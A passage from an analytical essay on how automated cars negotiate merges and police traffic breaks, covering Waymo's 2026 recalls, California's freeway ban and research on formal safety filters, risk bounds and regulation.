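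A formal envelope would have helped only if its designers had included closed lanes among the states to avoid. Even then, the filter could enforce the rule only if the sensors or the map identified the closure. The June update addressed both problems by improving the recognition of work zones, ranking them above other freeway hazards and making the cars slow down when they might be in one. The eight entries in October and early November show that this was not enough.

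An earlier recall in May 2026 also involved a failure to stop. On faster roads, a Waymo might slow down but not stop when it detected a lane that could be too flooded to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 entries in the autumn, but this is weak evidence that they were safe. Even if each entry had a one-in-five chance of a collision, there would be about a 9 percent chance of no collisions in all 11.

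### The traffic break and the freeway ban

On November 6, 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while they cleared debris from the road. They were using a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or stop everyone behind them. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a passenger's video of the incident. A Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitated. A patrol car swerved into the opening, and the Waymo returned to the line. Rivers adds that the Waymo had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

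The encounter has the form of implicit bargaining. The Waymo tentatively tried to pass, the police moved a car to block it, and the Waymo gave up. This would be normal between two private drivers. Here, trying to bargain was a mistake because the police had already decided that nobody could pass, and their decision was not negotiable.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan calls driving a social behaviour. He argues that human drivers cope with their first traffic break because they can infer what the officer in a swerving patrol car with flashing lights wants them to do. He also describes a driver who moves along the edge of the lane marking to announce a merge, which is the signal that the car at the end of its lane would need to send. An automated car has to be able to send signals like this and recognise when somebody has the authority to overrule them.

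Nobody reported a citation for the Interstate 280 incident, although KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* had said that police could issue notices to robotaxi operators from July. California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded to the freeway incidents by barring Waymo from all freeways in the state starting November 11, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department's main reason, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), was that the cars kept entering active work zones, but the traffic break also contributed. The ban remains until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

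*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo, which operates in 15 US cities, then paused its freeway driving in other markets too. On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, both of which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy for the problem with closed lanes and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime.

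The second recall concerned junctions where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, before it filed the recall.

This looks at least partly like a memory problem. An officer's signal still applies after a van has driven between the officer and the car, but losing sight of the officer apparently made the Waymo move when it should have waited. In the Flashlight experiment, the shielded agents instead became too cautious when they lost sight of each other.

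The recalls over school buses, flooded lanes, work zones and hand signals all concern cars that were too ready to proceed. They are strong evidence that caution isn't the only problem with robotaxis, but much weaker evidence that Waymo's push for assertiveness went too far. In its filings on the school buses and the work zones, Waymo blames a change in prediction, wrong priorities and failures of recognition. A car that drives into a closed lane because its software missed the cones, for example, isn't trying to take priority over another road user.

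### Crash rates and collisions from behind

Waymo's cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to company figures that Rivers cites. For every 100 such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, the robotaxis had 5. Even if hesitation caused all 5, it would account for far fewer serious crashes than human error does. However, the figure doesn't include delays or crashes between other vehicles that had to swerve around a stationary robotaxi.

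Some of the remaining crashes are serious. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are both investigating.

WDEF also reports 696 crashes involving Waymos since 2021. This count is less useful because it doesn't include the distance driven or who hit whom.

This evidence does not establish that hesitation causes collisions from behind. Neither of these figures separates out such collisions, and Waymo does not blame hesitation for a crash in any of its recall explanations. Hesitant robotaxis could still plausibly get hit from behind more often than other cars, since drivers do not expect them to stop.

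Even a high share of collisions from behind would not prove the idea, because the share also rises when robotaxis avoid other kinds of crashes. Suppose human drivers have 40 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 20 of them. Robotaxis that avoid 80 percent of the other 20 crashes, but are hit from behind just as often, would have 24 crashes over the same distance. The share of collisions from behind would rise from 50 to 83 percent, although their number would stay the same. To test the idea, researchers would need the number of these collisions per kilometre for robotaxis and for human-driven cars on the same streets, and recordings of what the robotaxi did in the seconds before each one.

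They would also have to separate the robotaxi's contribution from that of the driver behind, because some crashes happen only when a needless stop coincides with a distracted driver. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 50 kilometres an hour brakes at 3 m/s² for no visible reason, with another car one second behind it. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² comes about 7 metres closer and has 7 metres to spare. A driver looking at a phone who takes 3 seconds to respond hits the robotaxi at a closing speed of about 30 kilometres an hour.

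Under RSS, only the driver behind would be responsible for a rear-end collision, as long as the robotaxi braked no harder than the model allows. A robotaxi could therefore stop repeatedly without good reason, and be hit several times, without breaking its guarantee.

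## Designs that keep a guarantee and allow more negotiation

In the worked merge, RSS requires 103 metres behind the automated car. Several research groups have designed planners and filters that would let such a car negotiate in tighter traffic while keeping some formal guarantee. Most of these designs weaken either the proof's assumptions about other people or the guarantee itself.

| Design | What changes | What one can still prove |
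|---|---|---|
| Planner that foresees its filter | Nothing in the envelope | No collision, under the original assumptions |
| Belief-space filter | The car rules out behaviour it considers unlikely | No collision, if people never do what the car has ruled out |
| Probabilistic barrier function | Prediction errors follow a known distribution | The barrier condition holds with a chosen probability at each step |
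| Divided duty to avoid a collision | Others do their share | No collision, if everyone does their share |
| RSS with messages or negotiated priority | Others can agree to make room | No collision under RSS, unless the design also changes the distance formula |
| Bounded-risk lane change | Minor collisions become acceptable | No collision above a chosen severity |

### Planning with the filter in view

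A planner that ignores its filter can choose a fast route past another car, only for the filter to interrupt it with emergency braking. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, designed a planner that includes these interruptions in its forecasts. In their motorway example, an automated car wants to overtake a human driver who may be heading for either lane. The planner repeats four steps:

1. It estimates from the driver's recent movements how likely each intention is, and how consistently the driver is acting on it.
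2. It builds a tree of possible futures, choosing branches that differ as much as possible.
3. Wherever the filter would override the plan in one of these futures, it inserts the override and its cost.
4. It chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost, carries out the first one and starts again.

The filter still checks every action against the worst the human could do, so a wrong forecast can make the drive slower or less comfortable but cannot invalidate the proof.

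Tests of the planner used 50 recorded human trajectories for overtaking and another 50 at a junction. The baseline planner predicted people in the same way and penalised getting close to them, but ignored the filter. On average, accounting for the filter lowered the drive's score on the planner's cost function by at least 16 percent. In one run, the car stayed behind the human in the left lane until the human had moved right, then overtook without an override.

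This can help a merging car arrive beside a gap at the right speed, but any gap that was too short before remains so. The planner also assumes that people do not react to the car, so it cannot choose a movement to try to persuade somebody to make room, which is the main thing a negotiating driver does.

### Counting on what the car will learn

A conventional worst-case filter treats its uncertainty about another person as permanent. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of a car that cannot tell whether somebody about to cross the road is on foot, moving at up to about 2 metres per second, or on a Segway, moving at up to about 8. The filter has to allow for the higher speed throughout the encounter, even after the person has taken several slow steps.

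A belief-space filter assigns a probability to each possibility about a person, such as that they are riding a Segway, and updates it as the person moves. When the probability of "Segway rider" falls below 20 percent, the filter stops protecting against movements that only a Segway rider could make. It also accounts for information the car will gain later, so it can allow an action now if that information will arrive before the car has to commit. At a merge, the possibilities might be that the driver behind is dropping back or closing the gap.

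In 1,000 simulated encounters with an opponent trained to cause failures, the car stayed safe in 94.3 percent of runs with a belief-space filter and completed its task in 99.8 percent. With a filter that considered only positions and speeds, it stayed safe in 77.7 percent and completed its task in 37.6 percent. The second filter allows for everything the opponent might do, so in theory it should have been safer. But both filters were neural-network approximations, because the problem has 18 dimensions and exact computation becomes impractical above about seven.

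Earlier work had proved that a belief-space filter prevents collisions under the strong assumption that the other person never does something the car has ruled out. The trained opponent learned to move so that the car's probabilities stayed nearly equal, so the car took longer to identify it.

Hu therefore replaced the assumption with a statistical test. The test simulates many encounters, counts the unsafe ones and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the limit is wrong. Hu also trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the car would make correct inferences about the other person. Running the test only on situations where the classifier predicts correct inferences separates inference errors from filter errors.

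| | All starting situations | Situations the classifier trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated encounters | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Unsafe encounters | 438 | 107 |
| Unsafe encounters with wrong inference | 338 | 101 |
| Certified safety rate | 97.34% | 99.21% |

Without the classifier, the inference failed in 475 encounters, and 71 percent of those were unsafe, compared with about 0.5 percent of encounters where the inference was right. Wrong inferences about the other person were therefore by far the larger danger. Requiring a wider margin everywhere would also raise the certified rate, but it would restrict the car even in situations where its inference is right.

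The classifier rejected about 4.7 percent of starting situations. In those cases, the car has to return control to a human driver or switch to a more conservative filter. A robotaxi without a human driver has only the second option, so it would be as cautious as before.

A certified safety rate of 99.21 percent allows about one unsafe encounter in 127. Hu reasonably expects ordinary people to cause fewer failures than the trained opponent, but the certificate covers only that opponent. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about 11.5 million simulated encounters without a failure.

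The test also assumes that the car's actions do not change the distribution of encounters. Hu acknowledges that this may be false when the car strongly influences the other person, and points to newer statistical methods that might help. This is a serious gap for a merging car, because the purpose of edging towards the lane marking is to change what the other driver does.

### Bounding the probability of a violation

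*Probabilistic Safety-Assured Adaptive Merging Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lyu, Luo and Dolan, 2021) builds uncertainty into a control barrier function for motorway ramps. It models the error in the cars' predicted motion as a normal distribution whose mean and spread the car knows. The barrier condition then has to hold with a chosen probability, 99 percent in the main test.

For two cars in line, and leaving out the acceleration in the current time step, the condition limits how fast they may approach each other:

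$$c \le \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(D-\frac{R^2}{D}\right)-z\sigma$$

Here $c$ is the closing speed, $D$ is the distance between the cars' centres, and $R$ is the smallest distance allowed. $\sigma$ is the spread of the error in their relative speed, and $z$ is 2.33 for a probability of 99 percent. The last term is a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty.

The number $\alpha$ sets how quickly the car may use up the remaining distance, and Lyu and colleagues use it as a measure of driving style. They simulated an automated car meeting two others from a ramp, with two different starting speeds. Both times, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 15 moved the automated car up one place in the order, and it still kept the minimum distance, so a designer could make a car more assertive by changing only this number.

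A fixed $\alpha$ can lead to a state in which no permitted acceleration satisfies the condition. In one simulated merge, this happened at step 77, and the car later came closer than the minimum distance. The new controller predicts one step ahead and raises $\alpha$ when necessary, which kept the same merge safe. It can't protect a car that is already going too fast to avoid a collision.

In 400 simulated merges from random starting states, the car always kept the minimum of 8 metres. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.75 percent.

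The 99 percent also applies to only one time step, so it is easy to misread. If the errors were independent from step to step, the condition would hold throughout 100 steps only 37 percent of the time. Breaking it once need not cause a crash, because the condition takes effect well before the cars reach the minimum distance. The probability of a safe merge is therefore hard to infer from the percentage the designer sets.

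### Dividing the duty to avoid a collision

The filters made each of the two robots at the doorway do exactly half of the avoiding. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lets the shares differ by adding a number to each agent's barrier condition. The number is positive if the agent has to do more than an even share and negative if it may do less. The agents' numbers must add up to at least zero.

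One robot at the margin could then advance at 0.3 metres per second, provided the other's share requires it to retreat at least that fast. Cosner and colleagues proved that no agents collide if every agent satisfies its own condition. But if the second robot stands still instead of retreating, the first crosses the margin even though it satisfies the condition in its own filter.

Human drivers have not agreed on any shares of responsibility, so the team estimated them from recorded traffic in Boston's Seaport district. Much as people would ordinarily expect, the resulting model assigns a car more responsibility towards a vehicle in front than towards one behind, and assigns a car waiting at a junction a large responsibility towards traffic already crossing.

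The team then simulated 120 traffic scenes of 10 seconds each. They added 1 m/s² of acceleration to the planner's commands to make the planner drive irresponsibly, so that the filter would have something to correct.

| How the filter divides the duty | Recorded human driving that breaks the constraint | Rate of safety violations | Distance covered (the team's metric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the worst of others | 44.0% | 0.83% | 290 |
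| Even shares | 8.1% | 2.50% | 309 |
| Learned shares | 9.5% | 0.83% | 308 |

The first column supports the case for shared duties better than the safety results do. People broke the worst-case constraint in 44 percent of the recorded data, so they evidently rely on one another routinely. If the safety rates count scenes, the filters failed in one, three and one out of 120, and a difference of two scenes could easily be chance. The worst-case filter's one failure probably happened because the team let all the filters relax their constraints when no action satisfied them.

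Learning the shares is harder because a recording does not show whether a driver wanted to slow down or felt obliged to, as Cosner and colleagues observe. Their method therefore assigns as much responsibility as the recorded behaviour allows. This convention is sensible, but a different one would give different shares and therefore a different guarantee. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) defines responsibility as the willingness to depart from what one would otherwise do, and *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) continues this work with probabilistic shares.

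Cosner and colleagues also used the model to analyse crashes. In one, a car turned onto a road in front of another, which kept accelerating and hit it. The model at first assigned more responsibility to the turning car, but just before the impact the approaching car broke its own condition by much more. They concluded that turning was irresponsible but that the approaching driver was ultimately to blame, and acknowledged that this was one of many possible interpretations.

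Machines that can communicate do not have to guess the shares:

- *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation* (2023) changes them according to the risk each vehicle faces, including risk from its neighbours' neighbours, and uses a ramp merge as its example.
- *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) has the agents settle them by auction.
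- *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) gives more of the duty to the robot that can avoid the other with the smallest detour, then limits each share to what the robot can physically do.

That limit matters because a robot with a wall behind it cannot keep a commitment to retreat. None of these methods obliges a human driver to accept the share the machines have worked out.

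### RSS with messages and negotiated priority

RSS permits a car to wait beside a gap until the driver behind drops back, but gives it no procedure for asking the driver to do so. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) adds one for cars that can exchange messages. The merging car first checks whether the gap would be safe without anyone's help. If not, it sends a message to the car behind, giving the point where it wants to merge and the distance it will need. The other car brakes gently until it has opened that distance. If the other car refuses or doesn't reply, the merging car returns to the rules for merging without cooperation, and if no gap appears, it stops before its lane ends.

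The refusal causes a delay but doesn't remove the protection, because the merging car never substitutes a promise for the safe distance. Lin and colleagues assume, however, that no messages get lost.

They report that their method shortened merging time by 73.5 percent. That figure compares it with a planner that represents obstacles by Gaussian functions and can adjust its speed, and does not show what messages add to plain RSS. Their own results allow a fairer comparison:

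| Planner | Merging time | Distance needed to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, constant speed | 13.52 s | 300 m |
| Gaussian-based, adjusts its speed | 12.81 s | 160 m |
| Extended RSS without cooperation | 4.80 s | 128 m |
| Extended RSS with cooperation | 3.39 s | 75 m |

Cooperation reduced the time from 4.80 to 3.39 seconds, or about 29 percent, but most of the advertised gain was achieved without cooperation. The uncooperative version merged quickly by accelerating to about 30 metres per second. With cooperation, the other car slowed early, so the merging car could keep a constant speed. These figures all come from a single simulated merge with one other car nearby.

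Connected cars can also merge into smaller gaps. If the car behind in the worked merge is automated too, responds in half a second and guarantees braking at 6 m/s², it needs 39 metres instead of 103. This reduces the whole gap required from 147 to about 83 metres before any car slows down.

*Cooperative driving of connected autonomous vehicles using responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) rules*, by Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues, generalises the RSS rules to any road layout and adds a way for connected cars to detect and resolve deadlocks without a central controller. They checked in experiments that a car did not cause an accident when others slowed down or stopped without warning.

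*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes a procedure meant to work with human drivers too, who negotiate with lights, horns and changes of speed. When one car merges in front of another, the procedure divides the space ahead of the rear car into two areas. The merging car must stay out of the forbidden area, because entering it would be dangerous. With permission, it may enter the negotiable area, which would only inconvenience the rear driver. The merging car adjusts its position, asks for permission if it needs to, and only then moves over.

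This separates safety from politeness, which a single safe distance combines. In simulation, lane changes succeeded noticeably more often with the strategy than with RSS. However, Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance formula. Their version for one car following another leaves out acceleration during the response time and assumes that drivers brake harder at higher speeds. At the speed limit, it assumes that the follower brakes as hard as the car ahead can.

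If the speed limit in the worked merge is 30 metres per second, this formula requires a gap of 30 metres behind the merged car, whereas RSS requires 103. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more optimistic assumptions about human braking rather than from negotiation. Separating the two effects would require running the negotiation with the original formula.

### Accepting a minor collision

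Ioannou and Monteiro (2022), in *Highway Safety and Traffic Flow Analysis of Mixed traffic*, still plan for the worst case but accept collisions up to a set severity, measured by the difference between the two cars' speeds at impact. The merging car takes a gap only if no emergency stop during the lane change could cause a collision above that severity, which may be set to zero.

Until it finds such a gap, the car drives as if it were in both lanes. It calculates the acceleration for following the car ahead in its own lane and in the lane it wants to enter, then uses the lower one. It checks its distance to both cars and to the one behind the gap. It can also revise the severity it accepts from time to time, so a designer could have it accept less severity at first and more as its lane runs out.

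If the cars are connected, the one behind the gap also treats the merging car as if it were already in front and drops back.

Ioannou and Monteiro simulated motorway traffic with different mixtures of vehicles. Automated cars could slow traffic when they accepted no risk, but they matched the flow of human drivers once they accepted small risks. Connected cars improved both safety and flow without accepting any risk. In mixed traffic, automated and connected cars still behaved safely but did not improve flow significantly, and they made the motorway as a whole safer only when they made up a large share of the vehicles.

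### One merge under two designs

In the worked merge example, all cars travel at 30 m/s and the human driver behind brakes at 4 m/s². The example shows how differently a bound on severity and a bound on probability affect the required gap.

Accepting a collision at a speed difference of $r$ shortens the distance behind the automated car by $r^2/2b$, where $b$ is the human's braking rate. For a difference of 5 metres per second (18 kilometres an hour), that is 25/8, about 3 metres. Even a difference of 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) shortens it by only 12.5 metres, because a car that has slowed to that speed needs little more road to stop.

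For the probabilistic barrier function, suppose that the spread $\sigma$ is 1 metre per second, $\alpha$ is 1 per second and the minimum distance $R$ between the cars' centres is 8 metres. At equal speeds, $c$ is zero, so the condition requires $D$ to be at least 10.7 metres. For cars 5 metres long, that leaves a gap of about 6 metres.

| Design | Distance behind the automated car |
|---|---|
| RSS, original assumptions | 103 m |
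| Accepts impacts at up to 18 km/h | 100 m |
| Accepts impacts at up to 36 km/h | 90 m |
| Barrier condition holds with 99% probability | 6 m |
| Barrier condition holds with 99.9999% probability | 9 m |

A car with the probabilistic filter could merge into almost any gap it physically fits into, while a car with the bounded-risk filter would keep waiting. But the two designs protect against different events, and the probabilistic condition covers ordinary variations in speed but not emergency stops. If the automated car had to brake at 8 m/s² with the human driver 6 metres behind, the human's car would hit it after about 1.2 seconds. The speed difference would be roughly 32 km/h, and both cars would still be travelling at over 70 km/h.

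The last row also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. Going from one violation in a hundred to one in a million takes only 3 more metres because a normal distribution makes large errors extremely rare. Drivers who look up from a phone and brake late can cause large errors much more often than a normal distribution predicts.

Bounded severity saves a larger share of the distance when the cars are well matched. If both brake at 8 m/s² and the one behind responds in 0.3 seconds, the safe distance is 11 metres and the speed difference never exceeds 3 m/s, however short the gap. By this calculation, a car that accepted an impact of that severity would need no gap at all. Ioannou and Monteiro point out that even a small speed difference can have unpredictable consequences at high speed, so their controllers use a more cautious estimate, which still requires most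 of the 11 metres.

### Simulated drivers who suit the design

Nearly all of these results come from simulations in which the drivers mostly behave as the design assumes. Hu and colleagues' planner assumes that people don't respond to the automated car, and they tested it with recorded trajectories, which cannot respond. The planner still did better in a third test, where the other driver followed a standard car-following formula and changed lanes at random. Lyu and colleagues' two ramp cars kept a constant speed. Zhao and colleagues first assume that everybody knows the same priority rules and is willing to cooperate, but they also discuss what happens when negotiation fails.

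The simulation in *Coordination for Connected Automated Vehicles at Merging Roadways in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes courteous human drivers. Connected cars predict the human drivers' movements with a simple model, and a barrier-function filter corrects the plan when the prediction is wrong. The simulated humans follow a different model, so the filter does have some prediction errors to correct. But within 75 metres of the merge point, they treat a car from the other road as if it were already ahead of them and adjust their speed to follow it. They also aim for a two-second gap, which many drivers in UDV's motorway recordings did not keep. A car at the end of its lane would therefore find it much easier to merge among these drivers than on a real road.

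Better calibration could correct part of this, but data on how people drive around one another may not be enough. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of an automated car with 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human, and found that the accepted gaps differed. Simulated drivers fitted only to the human-to-human cases could therefore respond wrongly to the automated car that the simulation is meant to test.

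Hu's trained opponent is not excessively courteous, since it tries to cause a failure. But it is too adversarial to be a good model of negotiation, because it has nothing to gain from an agreement. A real driver behind a merging car might refuse the first request and accept the second, or start to make room and then change their mind.

Tests with people are rare. Oh and colleagues put 83 participants in a racing simulator and found that they were safer and more satisfied with a smooth safety filter than without one. They also felt more in control with it than with a filter that took over at the last moment. But these participants were driving the car that had the filter, so the experiment doesn't show how other drivers would negotiate with it. The merging test in which human players faced a car with a barrier function came closer to showing this, although the players were only acting out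 assigned driving styles.

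## Where a weaker guarantee can be justified

Whether a car may give up part of its safety guarantee to merge in tighter traffic depends on which part. People who complain that automated cars are too cautious often treat four different remedies as one, though each fails in a different way.

A designer can assume more reasonable behaviour from other people, such as harder braking by the driver behind in the merge example. The proof then covers fewer drivers, and the car detects a driver the proof doesn't cover only when that driver fails to brake hard enough.

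Accepting a bounded probability of harm means that some encounters will end badly even if everyone behaves as the model predicts. A low probability can still mean many crashes. If one merge in 10,000 ends in a collision, a fleet that merges a million times a day has 100 collisions a day.

A car can sometimes relax a less important rule without invalidating the proof that it avoids collisions. For example, a car stuck behind a broken-down van might cross a solid line when the next lane is empty, while its safety filter enforces the same distances as before. But the rule may serve a purpose that the filter doesn't cover. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses after their software prioritized clearing the road over staying stopped.

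Finally, the car can hand the decision to a person. If the filter still checks every action, the person can choose only among safe options, and the only downside is delay. If the person can override the filter, safety depends on their judgement rather than the guarantee, and a remote operator has to judge the situation from camera video.

### The same move at 10 and at 100 km/h

Suppose an automated car edges into a queue moving at 10 km/h and leaves 2 metres to the car behind. Another automated car forces its way into motorway traffic at 100 km/h and leaves 10 metres. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the second car has 100 times as much.

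The table uses the values from the worked merge. In the impact calculation, the automated car brakes at 8 m/s² just after merging, and the driver behind holds a steady speed for one second before braking at 4 m/s².

| | Queue at 10 km/h | Motorway at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance RSS requires behind the car | 6 m | 91 m |
| Distance left | 2 m | 10 m |
| Difference in speed at impact | 10 km/h | 38 km/h |
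| Speed of the car behind at impact | 10 km/h | 91 km/h |
| Automated car's own stopping distance | 2 m | 78 m |

The energy the first impact can absorb depends on the difference in speed, so it is only about 14 times greater on the motorway. But the car behind is still travelling at 91 km/h, and if its driver loses control, it can hit a barrier or another car with most of its original energy.

In the queue, the likely result of a collision is a dent, and both cars' occupants share the risk. But a cyclist riding between the lanes could be badly hurt at the same speed, so a weaker limit should apply only when nobody that vulnerable is near. On the motorway, the driver behind and the people following bear much of the risk, while the automated car's passengers get most of the benefit.

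None of these people agreed to the manoeuvre. Drivers do accept some risk by using the road, and most have edged into a queue themselves, so the risk is at least partly reciprocal. But that hardly justifies forcing a gap at 100 km/h. Even the automated car's passengers, who chose to ride in it, probably didn't choose its braking assumptions.

The slow car can also abandon the manoeuvre. It can stop within 2 metres, with one corner over the lane marking, and wait to see whether the other driver makes room. On the motorway, the driver behind loses their safe distance as soon as the automated car enters the lane, so they have already been put at risk even if it moves back out a few seconds later.

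A car that waits in the queue delays its passengers and everybody behind it, but its next attempt is no harder. On the motorway, a car that rejects every gap may have to stop at the end of its lane, where it needs a much longer gap than before. The best argument for taking a short gap at speed is that caution now can make the next merge more dangerous. But the car could usually have slowed a little earlier and joined behind the other driver, so this is a stronger argument for better planning than for forcing a gap.

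### Judging cars by their crash record

One way to decide whether a weaker guarantee is justified is to count crashes. According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves popularised the view that automated cars should be on the road once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers. More people would die if we waited for perfect cars. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so a 10 percent reduction across all driving would save about 4,000 lives a year.

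The same reasoning can count against a strict envelope. If the envelope makes robotaxis so slow that people go back to driving themselves, and those people crash more often than robotaxis do, the envelope has made the roads more dangerous.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that nobody can measure the safety record well enough. They think society will demand a thousandfold improvement on human drivers, to one death per billion hours of driving. Showing that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and they say the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They also say that checking a simulator against reality is as hard as checking the car. A new planner might do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't reproduce.

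The objection is strong for deaths. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would therefore have had a 44 percent chance of causing no deaths over that distance. Injuries and dents are much more common, so a company can learn fairly quickly from crash statistics whether edging into slow queues causes many minor collisions, but it would take far longer to learn that a motorway manoeuvre is deadly.

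A fleet's overall safety record also doesn't justify every manoeuvre it makes. Suppose a fleet prevents 100 serious crashes a year through its fast reactions and causes 5 by forcing gaps. The net reduction of 95 is a good reason to have the fleet but not to force gaps, because the reduction would be 100 if it never forced them. To justify the manoeuvre, the company would have to compare the fleet's crashes with and without it, including crashes caused by waiting.

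### Why a lower average may not be enough

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, agree that automated cars should be safer than human drivers on average, but they say this is not enough.

Part of their case is that comparing a fleet's overall safety record with that of human drivers can mislead. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, so a fleet can look much better than human drivers just by using safer roads. They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a new car's safety features hide the failings of its automated driver. A new car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average older car, even though its automated driver is worse than a person driving the same new car.

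Their other objections would apply even if the statistics were perfect. They imagine that automated cars halve road deaths but that every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. A lower total doesn't compensate the people whose risk has gone up, especially if they were already vulnerable and never use the cars.

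Koopman and Widen also hold that a computer driver should meet the standard of care the law sets for people. Courts judge the particular act, so a driver with a clean 40-year record is still guilty if they run a red light while drunk. Likewise, a manufacturer shouldn't be able to excuse a reckless merge by pointing to crashes its cars avoided elsewhere.

One example, inspired by a real robotaxi crash, shows how assuming good behaviour can go wrong. An automated car is preparing to turn across oncoming traffic at night. A speeding car is approaching in a turn-only lane, so the automated car calculates that the other car will have to slow down and turn. Instead, the other car goes straight on without slowing. The automated car, which has already started its turn, makes an emergency stop in the other car's path and is hit.

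The other driver broke the rules, but Koopman and Widen still call the turn unduly risky. They want automated cars to plan for foreseeable violations, such as speeding, rolling through stop signs or using the wrong lane. They add that the wait would probably have been short, because there was little traffic at that hour. They would also count every crash in a car's safety record, including those that were legally somebody else's fault. A fleet that gets hit from behind twice as often as human drivers has a safety problem, even if the driver behind is always to blame.

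Their approach would probably allow the slow merge. A careful person merges this way too, provided they signal, check for cyclists and stop if the other driver refuses to let them in. The approach would rule out forcing a gap, however safe the fleet is on average.

Ordinary prudence may also permit more than RSS does, since many drivers in UDV's recordings joined the motorway through gaps shorter than the worked merge requires. But common behaviour isn't always careful, and a court usually decides whether it was after something has gone wrong, while a safety filter needs a numerical limit beforehand.

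### Fixing the assumptions by law

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to supply those numbers. The strict guarantee they defend depends on a public list of what each driver may assume about the others. The values could differ between human and automated drivers, and between dry and icy roads.

There are good reasons to take this choice away from manufacturers. A company that assumes harder braking gets faster cars, and the driver behind bears part of the added risk. If all companies had to use the same values, none could gain an advantage by being slightly less careful than its competitors. The people at risk can also influence a public decision, although that isn't the same as consent. But a regulator can't predict how hard the next driver will brake any better than anyone else can.

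IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of behaviour that a safety model has to make assumptions about, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. It doesn't set the values, so two manufacturers can both comply while their cars need very different following distances.

European law does set some. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a visible pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h and a visible cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. If another car cuts in while travelling 60 km/h slower, the automated vehicle must avoid it only if the collision was at least 1.64 seconds away and the other car had been visible for 0.72 seconds before cutting in. The thresholds are looser for vehicles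 with standing or unbelted passengers, who could fall if the vehicle braked hard. Manufacturers may use other values if they show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

The rules for turning into a road matter most for negotiation. Traffic with priority should not have to slow down, which is close to the requirement rejected in RSS as overcautious. But the regulation also sets an absolute minimum, based on a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². When a vehicle turns across oncoming traffic, dense traffic can justify making the oncoming drivers slow down to that extent. This is a legal version of the first trade, in which the drawbacks of waiting affect how much the car may impose on others.

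The European values cover less than those in the worked merge, although they look more cautious. Suppose the automated car turns in at 18 km/h in front of a driver travelling at 50 km/h. With the European values, that driver needs about 26 metres to slow to the same speed. With the original values, RSS requires about 45 metres, because it also allows for an emergency stop by the automated car.

The regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. It suggests a guide figure of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation, which is a tenth of the human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use and 100 times their target rate.

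A limit on deaths allows far more collisions in the slow merge than in the motorway merge. Suppose a car merges ten times an hour. If one motorway collision in ten is fatal, the car may have one collision in 10 million merges, provided it never causes a death in any other way. If only one slow knock in a million is fatal, the same limit would allow a knock in every hundredth merge. Nobody would accept such a car, so a limit on deaths has to come with limits on injuries and damage.

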